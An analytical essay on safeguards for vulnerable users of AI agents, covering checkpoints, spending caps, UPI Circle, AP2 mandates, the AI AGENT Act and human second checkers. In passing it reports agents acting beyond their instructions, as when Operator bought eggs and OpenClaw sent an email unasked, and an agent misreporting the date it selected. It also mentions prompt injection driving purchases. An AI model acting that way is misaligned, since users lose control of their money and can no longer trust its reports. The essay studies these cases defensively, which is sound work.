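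Morae often paused at the wrong time. In a separate test on 256 tasks, it paused at about 70% of the moments when it should have, compared with 59% for Operator. About 40% of its pauses were unnecessary or came too early. On tasks where no pause was needed, it completed 45% and Operator completed 56%, so worse results on simple requests offset some of its benefit. Morae used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a current model would probably be better at judging when to pause.

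The idea especially suits users who cannot check an agent's work, because they only have to state their own preferences. The widow doesn't need to know the rules to say whether she would rather collect her pension at the post office or have it paid into the bank. But the agent has to distinguish preferences from questions that have a correct answer. If it asks her to choose between the lower and higher income categories as if either were acceptable, she may pick the one that sounds better.

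### How often to interrupt

An agent that works through many steps also has to decide when to stop for a check. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people use commercial agents. When the final result looked wrong, people usually searched the record from the beginning for the first wrong step, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid everything after that. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Checking every step was no better, and one participant said they would rather do the task themselves.

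The researchers turned this pattern into a model that chooses the checks that minimise the user's time. Suppose she has checked everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. If each kind of work takes the same time at every step, the expected time to finish the task is

T(*i*, *j*) = C + P(no error)·V(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*)·[(*m* − *i*)·D + K + (*j* − *m* + 1)·R + V(*m* − 1)]

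C is the time to confirm the result at step *j*, D is the time to inspect one step when looking for an error, K is the time to explain the correction, and R is the time the agent needs to redo one step. The sum runs over every step *m* at which the first error could have occurred. V is the shortest expected time from a given step to the end, assuming the best timing for all later checks. A computer finds that timing by working backwards from the last step.

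Checks are closer together when the agent's steps are less reliable and further apart when confirmations take longer. In the shopping task used in the test, each step had an 87.5% chance of being right, so an agent would complete eight steps without an error only about a third of the time. Leaving the check until the end therefore usually means going back to correct a mistake.

In the test, 48 people from a university community each supervised simulated agents on seven tasks, six of which contained an error. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end. Nearly all of the time saved came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time. The extra checks shortened tasks with errors in the middle by 2% and lengthened tasks with late errors by 4.5%. Still, 39 of the 48 participants preferred the extra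 checks.

The model assumes that every task has a clearly right and wrong result and that a user who looks at a wrong result will recognise it, so its detection rate is 100%. That simplification is reasonable for one of the tasks, where the user checks whether an onion went into the soup in a cooking game, but it is far off for the widow's income code.

If the user misses most errors, asking her to check steps wastes time and, worse, hides the errors she approves from later searches. When she approves a step, the model treats everything before it as correct. If she has approved a wrong income code, any later search for the cause of a problem will start after the step that introduced the error. Frequent checks by someone who cannot recognise the errors would therefore make the record look more reliable without making it more accurate.

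The model also measures only time, so an error that nobody finds adds nothing to the total. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that real mistakes can cost money or be irreversible, and they suggest requiring checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

Their finding about early errors does apply to forms, as long as the user can judge the answer. For example, FormBharo should read back the caller's answer about pregnancy before an error leads it to ask several questions that don't apply to the caller.

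### When the answer is nearly always yes

The approval fatigue that Anthropic describes among programmers is a form of habituation, in which people respond less and less to a repeated signal that rarely matters. If 4% of entries are wrong, the right answer to 96 out of 100 read-backs is yes, and a user soon learns to say yes before she has finished listening. Each session in the study by Zhou and colleagues lasted only about 15 minutes, so the study cannot show whether users would also habituate to its checks.

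Because of habituation, adding one question can make the user less careful with the others. Suppose the agent adds the income code to a call in which it already reads back four other entries, and this lowers the widow's chance of catching an error in each of those four from 80% to 70%. She loses 4 rupees on each of the four and 3 rupees on the added question itself, a total of 19 rupees. A company that adds confirmations as a precaution could easily make its users less safe.

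A form with 12 fields can wear out a user's attention in a single call, even if she rarely uses an agent. The widow may also say yes because she has spent her life agreeing with officials. The people in Bangalore who said "Yes Sir" to a recording had certainly not been worn down by months of its questions. Longer gaps between calls would not prevent this kind of deference.

An agent can reduce both problems by asking questions that can't be answered with "yes". It can ask "Were you born in 1957 or 1958?", so that she has to choose, or ask for the year again a few questions later and compare the two answers. This takes longer than a read-back, and if the transcription software makes the same mistake both times, the two wrong answers will match.

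The agent could also reverse the question and ask, "Is there anything I should change?" A caller who says yes by reflex would then cause an unnecessary repetition instead of letting an error through. This accepts more false objections (*f*) in return for a higher detection rate (*d*), which is worthwhile when redoing the work is easy and a mistake is serious. It would not help with a caller who stays silent or thinks it rude to ask for changes.

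### Who should ask the question

All of these designs have a weakness if only the agent asks the question, because the question then relies on the agent's own record of what it did. The most common error Zhou and colleagues saw in their first study was a mismatch between what an agent reported doing and what it did. In one case the agent's list of steps gave 4 July as the start date of a trip, but the screen showed that it had selected 9 July. A user asked to confirm 4 July would have correctly said yes, and the trip would still have started on 9 July.

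The system that carries out the action is in a better position than the agent to ask the user to confirm it. A bank can read out the amount and recipient from the payment order it is about to execute, so the user will hear any error the agent made in them earlier. M-Pesa's name check already works this way. Safaricom looks up the name that belongs to the number it is about to credit, whether a person or an agent typed the number and however any mistake came about.

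For this to work, the user's answer has to reach the bank without passing through the agent, because an agent that misunderstood the instruction may also misunderstand the reply, or answer for the user. The bank also has to wait for the answer and ask again if the order later changes. The agent can still help by explaining beforehand what the bank will ask and why.

Most banks and offices would have to offer more than they do now to make this work. A pension office would need a system that calls applicants back and speaks their language, and some applicants would not pick up or would suspect fraud. The call would probably be worth the trouble for checking the widow's account number and birth date. But it may not catch a wrong income category, because the agent may have sent exactly the category it intended to send. The office would then read that category back to her correctly, and she would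 have no more reason to object than when the agent read it.

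## Limiting what the agent is allowed to do

Unlike a confirmation, a limit works even if nobody objects at the right moment. If the widow's bank caps her phone agent's spending at 1,000 rupees a month, the agent cannot spend more than that, whether she listens carefully, says yes to everything or has forgotten that she gave it permission.

### How a cap bounds the loss

The most that an agent can pay out wrongly is roughly

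worst loss = cap per period × number of periods before the authority ends

The authority ends when someone revokes it or when it expires. A user who reads her bank statements can revoke it after the first bad payment, but one who notices nothing will never revoke it, so for her the expiry date matters as much as the cap.

Suppose the widow asks an agent to pay her electricity and phone bills, and it spends the whole allowance on the wrong things from the first month.

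| What ends the authority | Months | Worst loss with a cap of 1,000 rupees | Worst loss with a cap of 15,000 rupees |
|---|---|---|---|
| She hears about the first payment and complains | 1 | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| Her son looks at her passbook | 4 | 4,000 | 60,000 |
| It expires after a year | 12 | 12,000 | 180,000 |
| It expires after five years | 60 | 60,000 | 900,000 |

The larger cap and the five-year term are the most that an account holder in India can currently grant another person, according to Outlook Money's *BHIM rolls out delegated UPI payments with spending caps and long validity*.

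The formula is rough. If the cap resets on the first of each month, an agent that goes wrong on 30 June can spend June's allowance that day and July's the next. Each agent usually has its own cap, so a user with three agents could lose three times as much. The formula also counts only the money that leaves her account. If the agent pays a stranger's electricity bill instead of hers for four months, she may lose her electricity as well.

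A spending cap protects someone only if it is small compared with what she has. In the earlier example, the widow's pension was for people living on less than 2,000 rupees a month. A cap of 15,000 would not protect her, because her account would be empty long before the agent reached it. But a very low cap can block payments she needs. If her electricity bill comes to 1,200 rupees in a hot month and exceeds the cap, the agent can't pay it, and the bank may explain why in a text message she cannot read.

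Setting aside a fixed sum keeps losses from multiplying. With Reserve Pay, another Indian service, a customer reserves money from which a company can take several payments. *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that banks currently limit this to about $105 for up to 90 days. Payments stop when the money runs out, so the customer can lose no more than she reserved, however long she takes to notice a problem.

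### What each kind of limit stops and misses

A limit keeps the agent from doing things outside its authority, but it doesn't make the agent do the permitted things correctly.

| Limit | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Large payments, and small ones that add up | Wrong payments below the cap, and any mistake that has no price |
| Recipient | Payments to strangers | The wrong amount to the right company |
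| Purpose | Spending the electricity money on something else | A poor choice within the permitted purpose |
| Duration | Use of an old permission that everyone has forgotten | Damage before the expiry date |
| Preparing without submitting | Any effect on the outside world until a person acts | Mistakes which that person does not notice |
| A delay before the action takes effect | Mistakes that someone notices in time | Mistakes that nobody looks for |

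A list of permitted recipients probably suits the widow best. She pays perhaps three companies, and a bank clerk could enter them correctly with her in one visit. She would then need help only once, while the clerk was there, rather than every time the agent paid a bill.

Limits on what a payment is for are the hardest to enforce, because a bank sees the shop and the amount but not the reason. If a user tells the agent to buy her grandson's schoolbooks and it buys a toy from the same stationer, the bank can't tell the difference.

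Unlike the other limits, delays and unsubmitted drafts depend on someone noticing the mistake. A day's delay before a payment goes out helps a user who checks her account that evening, but if she can't check it, the payment only arrives a day later. M-Pesa's 15-second countdown had the same weakness.

A spending cap doesn't stop an agent from entering the wrong birth date on a pension form, but other limits can help. The pension office could let the agent submit one application for one person, and not let it withdraw a claim or change the bank account on an existing one. This would prevent several serious harms, including the diversion of a pension the applicant already receives. But the agent would still be allowed to enter a birth date, and it could enter the wrong one.

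In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that irreversible acts, such as sending an email to an outsider, call for stricter limits than reversible ones, such as drafting it. They also classify tasks by how hard the result is to verify, but that depends heavily on who is checking. Suppose a widow uses an agent to apply for benefits. A benefits clerk can verify the income category in a few minutes, but she cannot verify it at all. If the developer sets the agent's limits by what an expert could verify, the agent will have too much freedom for her.

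### Regret over actions that nobody approved

People who can follow what an agent does seem to want a firm line between preparing something and submitting it. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students did five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it. The students rated their desire for the agent to ask before acting at 4.65 out of 5 for this task, and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four. All 20 mentioned that it had sent the email without asking.

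The researchers call this reaction "delegation regret." The user accepts that the agent did the work well enough but regrets that it acted without approval. The reaction also appeared when the agent planned a student's schedule. Eight of the 20 were surprised that the agent had saved a file they had not asked for.

The email is an imperfect example of unauthorised action because the task was to draft *and send* it. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought something should have stopped the agent from sending it until a person had reviewed the text. So the agent may have followed the instruction and still done more than the student meant to allow. The students also rated the email the least successful of the five tasks (3.70 out of 5, against at least 4.30 for the others), so some of their discomfort may have been about its quality.

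Pochampally and her co-authors attribute the reaction to the email being irreversible and visible to someone else, not to high stakes alone. In the task they considered the most serious, the agent had to pick the final version of an assignment, and few students wanted it to ask first. But the agent only named a file and didn't submit it, so there was little to approve. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

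Users can feel this kind of regret only if they know what the agent did. The students could see that the email had been sent, but the widow wouldn't know if an application had been sent with the wrong income category. A company that judges its limits on the agent by complaints will therefore hear more from students than from her.

### India's UPI Circle

India already has a national system for limited delegation. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI), run by the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), lets people pay instantly from their bank accounts. In 2024 NPCI added UPI Circle, which lets an account holder authorize up to five other people to pay from her account. NPCI's *RBI Governor Launches Key Digital Payment Initiatives at Global Fintech Festival 2024* (2024) describes two versions. With partial delegation, the delegate starts each payment and the account holder completes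 it with her PIN. With full delegation, the delegate can pay without asking, up to 5,000 rupees per payment and 15,000 rupees a month.

Partial delegation is safer for an attentive account holder, but it is subject only to UPI's ordinary limits, which usually allow 100,000 rupees a day. A widow who enters her PIN whenever someone asks could lose more in one day with partial delegation than in six months with full delegation, so the cap on full delegation protects her better than the approvals do.

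In October 2025 NPCI opened UPI Circle to devices and software, which could include AI agents. Khaitan & Co's *Enabling Delegated Payments On UPI Rails* (2025) sets out the rules:

- Software can pay merchants in India, but not private individuals or anyone abroad.
- The caps are again 5,000 rupees per payment and 15,000 a month, and the total for the first 24 hours is 5,000.
- The account holder has to approve the link with two forms of authentication, and the two devices must be close together when she does.
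- Her bank must check the identity of the device and the user before each payment.

The last rule matters most because it puts the check outside the agent. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator only to find cheap eggs, and it bought them, with nothing but the instruction to stop it. A bank that enforces a limit of five thousand will block spending above it whether or not the agent understood the instruction. The linking rules help the poorest users less. The account holder manages the link in an app, so a caller with a basic phone probably cannot set these limits without someone else's phone and help.

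There is little public data on how many people use UPI Circle or how often delegates misuse it. The caps limit how much any one delegate can take, but it is unclear how often they have stopped a delegate from taking more.

NPCI presents UPI Circle as a tool for "supervised spending", in which the account holder sets the limits and monitors what the delegate does. This suits a father who gives his daughter an allowance at college. When the widow delegates to an AI agent instead of a person, she understands less about the payments than the agent does, so she can do little monitoring and has to rely mainly on the spending cap.

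A user is also more likely to lose the full monthly limit to an agent than to a relative. A son with access to 15,000 rupees a month of his mother's money rarely takes all of it, because he has to face her. A faulty program can repeat the same payment until the bank stops it, and three payments of 5,000 rupees take seconds. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) also warns of prompt injection, in which bad actors may plant text that an agent mistakes for its user's instructions, causing it to buy something. The rule that software can pay only merchants prevents payments to a swindler's personal account, but a dishonest shop could still receive her money.

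NPCI has been preparing a separate system for agents, the Unified Agentic Protocol. Deccan Chronicle's *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026) reported on 1 September that it would let agents make small payments without approval for each one. It is expected to build on UPI Circle and Reserve Pay, and Apetrei's sources said the limit on Reserve Pay could change for agents. NPCI was due to launch the protocol on 10 September but told the industry the evening before that the launch was on hold. The protocol still needed clearance from the Reserve Bank of India, and two people familiar with the matter expected NPCI to need a few more months before it sought approval again, according to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026). The open concerns include user protection and what happens when an agent exceeds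 its authority. Because the protocol could reach hundreds of millions of users, settling these concerns first seems worth a few months' delay.

### Recording what the user authorised

A bank or shop needs a record of a limit that it can check before it can enforce that limit. In payments this record is called a mandate, and it states what the agent may do, how much it may spend and for how long. UPI Circle's full delegation already uses one. According to Oracle's *UPI Circle (Full Delegation) APIs*, the account holder's app sends a request that includes an amount, and the payment provider gives the mandate a unique number.

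Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, applies the idea to shopping by AI agents. In the version Google launched in September 2025, a user who is present signs a *cart mandate*, which fixes the items and the price. If she wants the agent to buy something later without her, she signs an *intent mandate* with conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline. The bank or card network then receives a *payment mandate*, which shows that an agent took part. The signatures are cryptographic, so the other companies involved in the purchase can detect any later change to a mandate.

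In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (August 2026), Luitel argued that records like these can all be accurate and still not settle a dispute. In his example, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The shop can show that the order came through her account, the agent's provider that she said not to buy, and the payment service that the charge was made. But no record links the charge to the task she gave the agent.

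An agent can still buy from a shop after its user tells it not to if, for example, she connected it to her shop account weeks earlier. That connection gives the agent a digital token that permits purchases. The shop accepts the token and never receives her instruction, which stays with the agent's provider.

Luitel proposes that the provider turn each request into a signed record of what the agent may do on that task. Every step would carry a reference number for the task, which all the companies would keep. The shop would check the signed record before completing the sale, and would refuse to sell the shirt because the record did not allow a purchase. Each company would also keep its records in a form that reveals later changes. The reference number would need to be short-lived, since a permanent one could help companies track people.

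AP2 already meets part of this criticism, as Luitel acknowledges. Its mandates can show the limits the user approved and what each company saw. A shop that insisted on a valid AP2 mandate should have refused to sell the shirt, because the user had never signed one for a purchase. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to shops that still accept a general token and to what AP2 leaves open: how long companies must keep the evidence, how a customer can get it later, and who bears the loss.

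Turning her words into limits, which the provider does, is a harder problem for the widow. In Luitel's design, the user sees and approves the structured version before the agent starts. If she says "pay my electricity bill" and the provider records "pay any merchant up to 5,000 rupees", she may approve a limit that barely limits anything, and every later check will then show that the agent stayed within it. Luitel would also have the provider keep the original request, so that an investigator can compare it with the approved version. For a phone agent, the original request would be a recording of her voice.

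A user can check a mandate by ear much more easily than most of a pension form. "I can pay the electricity company, up to 1,000 rupees a month, until the end of March" contains a company, an amount and a date, all of which she knows about. If an agent asks her to confirm only one thing, it should probably be the mandate.

### The proposed AI AGENT Act

A U.S. Senate bill would make some of these limits a legal duty. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), S. 5051, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July, would give people the right to have an AI agent act for them on large online platforms. His June discussion draft, which has the same title, calls such software a "custodial user agent". The user must expressly authorise it to act in a way that is "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable".

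Under the draft, the agent must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and not act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request. It can't pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would register providers and could set the permitted scope of access for particular kinds of business.

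The most valuable clause for someone who cannot check an agent's work is the one that stops any contract, terms of service or "form of user consent" from waiving these duties. An agent's provider could not escape them by asking the widow to agree to something she did not understand. The record-keeping duty would help her less, because she would have to know that she could ask for the records and then find someone to read them to her. The clause on records does not say what form they must take.

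The bill also has large gaps. The draft covers platforms with more than 50 million US customers, so it would probably not apply to a state benefits office. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill as introduced does not address agents that take over a user's browser and act as if they were the user, which is how Operator and many other consumer agents work. The bill also leaves open who pays when an agent acts without authority. Luitel notes that it does not expressly require the chain of evidence needed in his shirt example.

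The draft also relies on secure ways for agents to deal with platforms, which "are not yet in place", according to Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which would have to find or write the standards, has started with agents that work inside organisations and left consumer agents for later.

Warner introduced the bill with no other sponsor, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee the same day. It is very unlikely to pass both chambers before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. If it doesn't, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Its prospects may be better in the next Congress, because Warner's party, the Democrats, will control both chambers and plan bills on AI and consumer protection, although EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and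 Liability* (2026) names no specific bill.

### Who sets the limits

In UPI Circle, the account holder sets the monthly limit, and in AP2, the user signs the conditions. Both depend on her being able to judge the settings. If she can't read them, whoever holds the phone will set them for her, or she will accept whatever the company suggests.

More settings would not help a user who cannot verify what the agent did. Pochampally and colleagues recommend separate permissions for different kinds of action, such as always asking before sending an email but never before searching files. But they warn, writing about computer science students, that if the choices become too complex, people may pick settings that are far too loose or too strict.

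The alternative is a safe default, which applies unless someone changes it. A bank could base it on the customer's past payments. If the widow's electricity and phone bills have come to between 500 and 800 rupees a month, the bank could set a monthly cap of 1,000, a quarter above the highest total. The agent could pay only those two companies, and its permission would expire after six months. At worst she would lose 6,000 rupees in payments. She would be protected even if she did not understand the settings.

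Who chooses the default cap matters because their incentives differ. A company that earns a commission on each purchase has a reason to set the cap high, while a bank that has to refund wrong payments has a reason to set it low, perhaps too low to be useful. A regulator has neither incentive, but it sets one figure for everybody. The cap of 15,000 rupees is reasonable for a family in Mumbai but too high to give the widow much protection. Regulators could set a maximum and require banks to set much lower defaults for customers with small accounts.

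Strict defaults also burden the people they are meant to protect. A literate customer can raise the cap in her app in a minute, but the widow may have to travel to a branch or do without medicine that costs more than the agent may spend. She knows her needs better than the bank does, so she should have a say in the cap. The agent can ask her which bills she wants it to pay, how much they usually are, and whether she expects a larger one soon. The bank can then use her answers to set the cap.

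Lowering a limit should be easier than raising it. She could cut the cap or cancel the permission immediately by saying so in any call, because the worst result of a misheard "stop" is usually a bill paid late. An increase could take effect after a day and require a second step, such as a call back from the bank. UPI Circle's lower cap for the first 24 hours follows a similar idea. But the second step can't be too difficult. If she has to take a bus to town to pay a bill of 1,200 rupees, she may read her PIN out to the agent, which could then spend up to the ordinary UPI limit.

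## Having someone else check the agent

The widow cannot check every entry on her form, but a clerk, a relative or another AI system could check the agent's work before it takes effect. How much this helps depends mostly on whether the checker would make the same mistakes as the agent.

### What a second check leaves behind

Suppose an agent gets 5% of forms wrong. If a checker misses 20% of the wrong ones, 1% of all forms are still wrong afterwards. If she misses 80%, 4% are still wrong.

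The same careful person can produce both results, depending on what she works from. Say that three-quarters of the errors arise when the agent transcribes the caller's answers, and the rest when it turns those answers into entries. A checker who listens to the recording can catch both kinds. A checker who reads the agent's transcript can catch only the second kind, because a transcript that says 2,500 rupees matches a form that says 2,500 rupees, even if the widow said 1,500. If *e* is the share of forms with an error, *s* the share of errors that come from a source the checker also relies on, and *m* the share of the other errors she misses, then

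errors left = *e* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*]

With the transcript, this gives 5% × (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 4%. With the recording, *s* is zero and the result is 1%. A check is independent if it does not rely on the agent's report or share the agent's causes of error, which keeps *s* close to zero.

Adding more checkers is a poor substitute for better evidence. (The table assumes that each checker misses 20% of the errors she could catch, and that they miss them independently of one another.)

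| Number of checkers | Forms still wrong, working from the recording | Forms still wrong, working from the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| One | 1% | 4% |
| Two | 0.2% | 3.8% |
| Three | 0.04% | 3.76% |

Real agents may be closer to the right-hand column than we would like. In tests of the phone agent FormBharo, the errors began with the transcription, so someone who checked its forms against the transcripts would have caught almost none of the errors.

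A checker also delays some correct forms. If 50 of 1,000 forms are wrong, a checker who stops 40 of them but wrongly rejects 10% of the correct forms also delays 95 correct ones. People may also take less care when they know someone else will look. If the developer relaxes and the agent's error rate rises from 5% to 10%, a checker who misses 80% of the errors leaves 8% of forms wrong, which is worse than the 5% without a checker.

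### Brokers and the three-way call

The most extensive evidence on adding a second check comes from American health insurance, where the agents are human. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs a federal marketplace where people buy their own insurance, often with a subsidy. A broker can fill in and submit the application for a customer, and the insurer then pays the broker a monthly commission.

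A broker needed only a person's name, date of birth and state of residence to open their record, according to KFF Health News' *Anti-Fraud Efforts Meet Real-World Test During ACA Enrollment Period*. Some brokers used these details to switch strangers to another plan or sign them up for one, and collected the commission. The victims could lose access to their doctors or receive a tax bill for a subsidy they did not qualify for.

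In the first half of 2024, CMS received 73,884 complaints of unauthorised plan switches and 134,368 of unauthorised enrolments (CMS, 2024). From 19 July, it blocked brokers from changing an existing enrolment unless they were already associated with it. Other brokers had to hold a three-way call with the customer and the marketplace's call centre, or have the customer submit the change.

Three months later, CMS (2024) published the first results. Plan changes made through brokers had fallen by nearly 70%, and changes to which broker received the commission by nearly 90%. Casework from complaints about unauthorised plan changes had fallen by only about 30%.

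The 70% figure is the most likely to mislead, because it counts honest changes along with dishonest ones. Some customers who wanted a better plan may have given up, or submitted the change without the broker. Complaints measure the harm more directly, but they miss everyone who never noticed the switch. People may also discover a switch months later, so early complaint counts could understate the rule's effect.

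In a rough comparison of the two official counts, complaints of unauthorised switches averaged about 12,300 a month from January to June and 8,500 a month in July and August. Complaints of unauthorised enrolments rose from about 22,400 a month to 24,600. The July rule applied only to existing coverage, as KFF Health News' *Biden Administration Tightens Broker Access to Healthcare.gov To Thwart Rogue Sign-Ups* noted at the time, so a broker could still sign up someone new without a call.

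#### Waits and workarounds

The head of a brokers' association said phoning the marketplace was "a nightmare in itself" and asked why this should be the customer's responsibility. CMS added support at its call centres and expected "minimal wait times". One Florida organisation that helps people enrol had no long waits, but it used a dedicated line. The October update gives no waiting times for ordinary callers, so it is unclear how much the rule burdens honest customers.

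Having the customer submit the change was often a weak check. Angry Bear's *CMS ramps up suspensions of health insurance agents registered with HealthCare.gov* reports that the broker made the changes on a commercial website and the customer clicked the final button, through a workaround that the dominant website had built. AI agents ask for similar confirmations, which have the same weakness.

The calls were supposed to be a check independent of the broker, but call centre staff identified the customer by details a dishonest broker already had, such as her name, address and date of birth. GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, reports that people had posed as the customer on three-way calls. In GAO's covert tests, the calls did not stop brokers from submitting applications for two fictitious people.

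InsuranceNewsNet's *Obamacare enrollment fraud?* describes a Florida man whose plan kept changing despite the new rules. While he was on the phone with the call centre to fix this, someone opened another policy in his name.

#### What happened next

Data from GAO on complaints that CMS later confirmed show switches and new enrolments moving in opposite directions.

| Year of complaint | Unauthorised plan switches | Unauthorised enrolments |
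|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 17,761 | 48,787 |
| 2024 | 87,544 | 170,880 |
| 2025 | 29,083 | 270,521 |

(GAO's table is missing the last digit of the 2024 enrolments. The yearly total of 258,424 in Becker's Payer Issues' *Unauthorized ACA enrollment, plan change complaints up fourfold since 2023* shows that it is a zero.)

Confirmed switches fell by two-thirds in 2025, while confirmed enrolments rose by 58%. The most obvious explanation is that dishonest brokers moved to new enrolments, where the checks are weaker. Since October 2024, a new application through the commercial websites has required a three-way call if it lacks a verifiable Social Security number or immigration document, but a broker who has the person's Social Security number can avoid the call. The figures could also reflect complaints about an earlier year's plan, and more people may have learned how to complain.

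This before-and-after evidence is much weaker than a trial, mainly because CMS did several things at once. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, CMS (2024) said it had suspended 200 brokers in the three weeks before 10 July and had begun telling states about suspensions sooner. By October it had suspended 850 (it reinstated 850 the following May), and in August it cut off two of about a dozen enrolment websites. Any of these actions could have reduced complaints. The time of year matters too, since people can generally change plans only during the yearly enrolment period or after an event such as a birth.

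CMS could have learned more by starting the calls in some states, chosen at random, a few months earlier than in the others. It could then have phoned a random sample of people whose plans had changed and asked whether they had agreed to the change. This would also have counted victims who did not know that their plans had been changed without their consent.

In 2025 CMS tightened its rules on documenting consent. But GAO found that CMS did not routinely review the documents, and two of the organisations GAO interviewed said brokers could easily forge them. CMS also did not tell people directly when a broker had enrolled them or changed their plan, and some found out from the tax office or at the doctor's.

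California, Georgia and New Mexico, which run their own marketplaces, go further. They send the customer a one-time passcode that a broker needs before acting for her, although California also accepts a three-way call. Officials in two of the three states told GAO that unauthorised switching was not a significant problem there. The passcodes may not be the only reason, since these states may differ from the rest in other ways. In its reply to the audit, CMS's parent department said it was preparing to require a one-time confirmation from all customers.

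A passcode is a better check than a date of birth because it goes to something the customer has, such as a phone. But GAO found applications that listed the same phone number for many different people, and some of the numbers seemed to belong to brokers. A passcode sent to a broker's number would go to the broker, whom the check was meant to stop.

The widow could probably use a passcode if she can read digits. It would show that she agreed to let the agent apply, but it wouldn't check her income category. For that, she would need a three-way call in which the clerk asks how much her son sends and picks the category himself. The American call centre only had to establish that the customer agreed.

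### Experts who check a chatbot's answers

Two Indian health services have had people routinely check an AI system's output. Both systems only give information, but the services' experience shows how experts behave when checking is added to a busy job.

CataractBot answers questions about cataract surgery on WhatsApp for patients of an eye hospital in Bangalore and the relatives who accompany them. *CataractBot* (Ramjee, Kulkarni et al., 2024) reports a first trial with 55 people, who said they trusted the bot because experts verified its answers. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment...* (Sachdeva, Ramjee et al., 2024) covers a later study that followed 318 users for 24 weeks.

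The bot replies in about nine seconds and marks its answer as unverified. The patient's surgeon receives the question and the answer, and says whether the answer is accurate and complete. If not, the surgeon types a correction, which the bot works into a new answer. Questions about appointments and insurance go to a coordinator instead of the surgeon. If nobody responds within three hours, the question also goes to a second expert.

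Five doctors and two coordinators did all the checking. They took 160 minutes on average to check an answer. Most of that must have been time before they looked at it, because they needed less than two minutes to correct an answer once they had rejected it. They approved 76% of 1,797 answers and rejected 18%. Nearly half of the rejected answers were just "I don't know" responses. Factual errors were rare. About 8% of the corrections to medical answers, or some 15 in 24 weeks, changed a fact, and most of the others added information.

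The share of answers that the experts approved rose from 66% in the first four weeks to 85% in the last four. Sachdeva and colleagues count this as an improvement in the bot, and much of it probably is, since a senior surgeon added many of the corrections to its knowledge base. But doctors who have approved hundreds of answers may also start to approve them more easily, and the logs don't show how much of the rise came from each cause.

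When the experts were busy, they skipped the questions they gained least from answering. They left 25% of the questions about appointments and other arrangements unanswered, compared with 1% of the medical ones. Most of the unanswered questions came in the rush on the day before surgery, when patients were anxious to know when to arrive. A correction such as "come at nine" applied to only one patient, so it could not go into the knowledge base and save the coordinator work later. A correction to a pension form would have the same limit, because the right entry depends on one woman's circumstances.

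The experts also disagreed. One doctor approved the answer that a patient could wash her hair after 10 days, and another changed it to two weeks. Both versions went into the knowledge base, and the bot sometimes gave one and sometimes the other. An agent could become inconsistent in the same way if two clerks who read a benefit rule differently both checked its answers.

ASHABot answers questions from community health workers in Rajasthan, who visit families in their villages and have three or four weeks of initial training. In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024) expected the workers' supervisors, who are nurse-midwives, to be too busy to check everything. So the bot sent them only the questions it could not answer from its documents, and it needed at least three nurses to agree.

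The bot could not answer 264 questions from the 20 workers, and referring those questions to nurses hardly worked. It sent the 15 nurses 6,915 requests, and they agreed to look at 1,491 of them. Only 19 of the questions, or 7%, got an answer that three nurses agreed on. Those answers took 59 hours on average, by which time the worker had usually asked someone else. The nurses received nothing for the extra work. Some feared that a record would show what they didn't know, and others needed facts that the question left out.

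Requiring three answers was sensible in principle, because nurses with limited training make mistakes. But each question drew only 2.3 answers on average, so the requirement blocked most questions. The answers also weren't always independent, because two of the nurses were neighbours who worked out their replies together and typed them on each other's phones.

More than four-fifths of the bot's answers came from its own documents, and the nurses did not check these. The researchers and their partner organisation monitored them during the study, and before the launch two doctors had rated samples of the bot's answers and found 94% and 85% of them accurate. If a form-filling agent asks for help only when it is unsure, and nobody monitors the rest of its work, its confident errors will get through. For example, it could mishear an amount as 2,500 rupees and have no reason to doubt it.

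*Editing with AI*, a 2025 study of Indian doctors who edited AI-written answers to patients, recommends that doctors verify every answer but notes that they couldn't keep up if each patient asked many questions. It suggests periodic audits as one safeguard. A pension office would have a similar problem. If a clerk needs five minutes to check a whole form, 10,000 applications a day would take about 100 clerks. Checking only the income category, at one minute per form, would take about 20. That seems a good use of the clerks' time, because the category is what the applicant is least able to check herself.

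CataractBot gives its answer first and has it checked later, which is acceptable for advice because the bot can send a correction. An agent that files a pension application before anyone checks it may leave an error in an official record. But a delay of 160 minutes, or even 59 hours, matters little for a payment that will take months to arrive, so the agent could hold the form until somebody has checked it.

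### Relatives and community workers

Most people cannot get a surgeon or a clerk to look at their forms, but many have a relative who could. Of CataractBot's 318 users, 164 were relatives or other companions. These companions were better educated than the patients and younger, with an average age of 38 compared with 64. Patients asked about food, bathing and screens, while companions asked more about medicines and preparing for the operation. So a relative may notice things that the user would not think to ask about.

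The widow's son can check the account number against her passbook, and he knows when his father died and how much he sends home. None of this information comes from the agent, so he is a good independent check on these entries. He is probably little better than his mother at checking the income category, because he may never have seen the rule either.

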